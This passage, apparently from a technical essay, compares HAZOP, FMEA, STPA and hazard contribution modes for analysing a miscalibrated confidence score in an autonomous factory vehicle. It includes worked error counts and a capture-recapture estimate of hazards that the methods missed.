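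Guidewords also overlap. For example, an outdated calibration can appear under both "late" and "more". Guiochet does not consider this a problem, because the aim is to find the hazard, whichever guideword reveals it. Qi and colleagues suggest that a hazard found at several nodes may occur more often and deserve priority. Their suggestion is doubtful for a confidence score, because the number of entries depends on how finely the team divided the system.

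A more practical concern is that five guidewords, four users and five areas make 100 rows. Guiochet's studies each took less than half a month of one person's work, even with more than 2,000 deviations, so 100 rows are manageable. The factory team can also describe a cause once and refer to it in the rows for each user, as long as the team works out the consequences for each user separately.

The most serious objection is that a HAZOP usually considers one deviation at a time. Suppose that blocked paths become twice as common, so the calibration is out of date, while the model also reports 0.99 for verdicts that should score 0.90. The errors in each score group double, and the gate accepts two groups instead of one:

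| Case | Wrong verdicts accepted a day | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 80 | – |
| More: 0.90 reported as 0.99 | 230 | 150 |
| Late: twice as many blocked paths | 160 | 80 |
| Both, if the increases simply added up | 310 | 230 |
| Both, as calculated | 460 | 380 |

The two worksheet rows together understate the increase by 150 errors a day. The gate's diagnostic coverage does not reveal this, because it is 47% for both the inflated score alone and the combination. The daily sample would easily detect the combination if the labels arrive on time, because it would contain about 53 errors and the alarm level is 18.

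Five guidewords give ten pairs, but the number grows quickly once the team treats different users and areas separately. The team should start with pairs that share a cause, such as new lighting that inflates the score and slows the model. It should also examine pairs in which one deviation disables the alarm for another.

### What other methods would find

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from component failures, would readily find a broken camera, a lost message or a faulty gate in the factory vehicle. It could also include a bad score if the analyst counted that as a failure. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) includes such a failure for a car's collision-warning system, where one component estimates the probability of a collision. The failure mode is an erroneous estimate, and its risk rating of 80 out of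 125 is the joint highest in the study.

That row does not distinguish an estimate that is too high from one that is too low. It lists a software defect as the cause, and functional tests and code review as the proposed actions. Code review would not reveal that a trained model's answers at 0.99 confidence are right only 90% of the time.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands that could be unsafe. The team draws the system as a set of control loops, and then examines each command under four fixed headings. For the vehicle's command to drive on, these might give:

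| Heading | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command causes a hazard | Nobody answers a request, and the vehicle blocks a fire door |
| Giving the command causes a hazard | The vehicle drives on although the path is blocked |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The operator approves a picture, but a person steps into the path before the vehicle moves |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The vehicle treats approval for one stretch as approval for the next |

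A HAZOP of the score could easily miss the person who steps into the path after the operator's approval, because the score may have been accurate and on time. It also has no row for the 80 errors that the gate accepts on an ordinary day, because they do not depart from the design intent. In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) identify a basic difference between HAZOP and STPA, which is that only HAZOP assumes the intended function does not itself cause accidents. A HAZOP team can partly close the gap by adding a row for an ordinary day.

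STPA can also treat a manager as part of a control loop. An inflated score makes the vehicle stop less often, so a manager who sees only the number of stops may raise the speed limit. Advocates of STPA consider such decisions central. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) notes that few of the causes of the Texas City refinery explosion were random device failures and that flawed management was an important contributor.

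STPA is less helpful for finding why the score led to an unsafe command. Heikkilä and colleagues found that the STPA handbook gives a less defined process for writing accident scenarios than for the earlier steps. The guidewords can help here because they prompt the team to consider inflated, reversed and missing scores separately.

The hazard contribution modes of Smith and colleagues classify hazardous outputs by whether the developers expected the performance and whether the output was accurate. The modes set separate limits for accuracy and safety. For example, a calibration tolerance of one percentage point would pass a score of 0.99 even if answers with that score were right only 98% of the time, although the gate would then accept twice as many errors as the score implies.

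| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | Possible factory example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car correctly measures its distance from lane markings that workers have removed | The 80 errors accepted at a correct score of 0.99 |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make a lane boundary seem farther away | A known overstatement in dim light exceeds the safe limit |
| Unexpected and accurate | An aircraft takes a learned left turn when the rules of the air require a right turn | The verdict is right for the old vehicle, but the new trailer is wider |
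| Unexpected with error | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | Reflective film raises the score of a wrong verdict |

These modes can help challenge a claim that an accurate score must be safe. Smith and colleagues propose using them alongside FMEA and leave interactions between components out of scope. They illustrate the modes with examples but do not measure how many hazards an analyst finds with them.

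### Published comparisons

Heikkilä and colleagues provide the closest comparison of HAZOP and STPA. Two researchers applied HAZOP and three applied STPA to the same autonomous container carriers. The two analyses took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios. The study gives no hazard counts and does not examine a learned component separately. The teams also exchanged some ideas at the start, which may have made their results more alike.

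Guiochet compared his version of HAZOP with a preliminary hazard analysis, in which a safety analyst and robotics experts list hazards in a workshop. For the walking aid, the workshop found six of the 16 hazards in the final list, and HAZOP found all 16. This result favours HAZOP, but it comes from one project, and Guiochet developed the version he tested.

Other studies compare STPA with older methods but leave HAZOP out. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students use FMEA, fault trees and STPA. STPA produced more software safety requirements but took inexperienced analysts longer. The methods did not differ significantly in ease of use.

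*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) does examine learned components, but it compares ordinary STPA with an extended version that also covers the model's development. Ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards, while the extended version took longer. So none of these studies shows whether HAZOP finds more or fewer hazards in a learned component than another method does.

The hazard counts from Sulaman and colleagues are a good reason to use more than one method. On the collision-warning system, FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 13 in common and 30 in total. The eight that only FMEA found contradict the STPA handbook's claim, cited by Heikkilä and colleagues, that STPA has always found everything the older methods found.

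The overlap also allows a rough estimate of what both methods missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If the two analyses were independent and every hazard was equally easy to find, the total would be about

$$N \approx \frac{21 \times 22}{13} \approx 35.5$$

That would leave five or six hazards that neither method found. The true number is probably higher, because two analyses tend to miss the same hard-to-find hazards. Two factory teams could apply the same formula to their separate worksheets. If their worksheets had few hazards in common, the teams would have good reason to meet again before the vehicle enters service.
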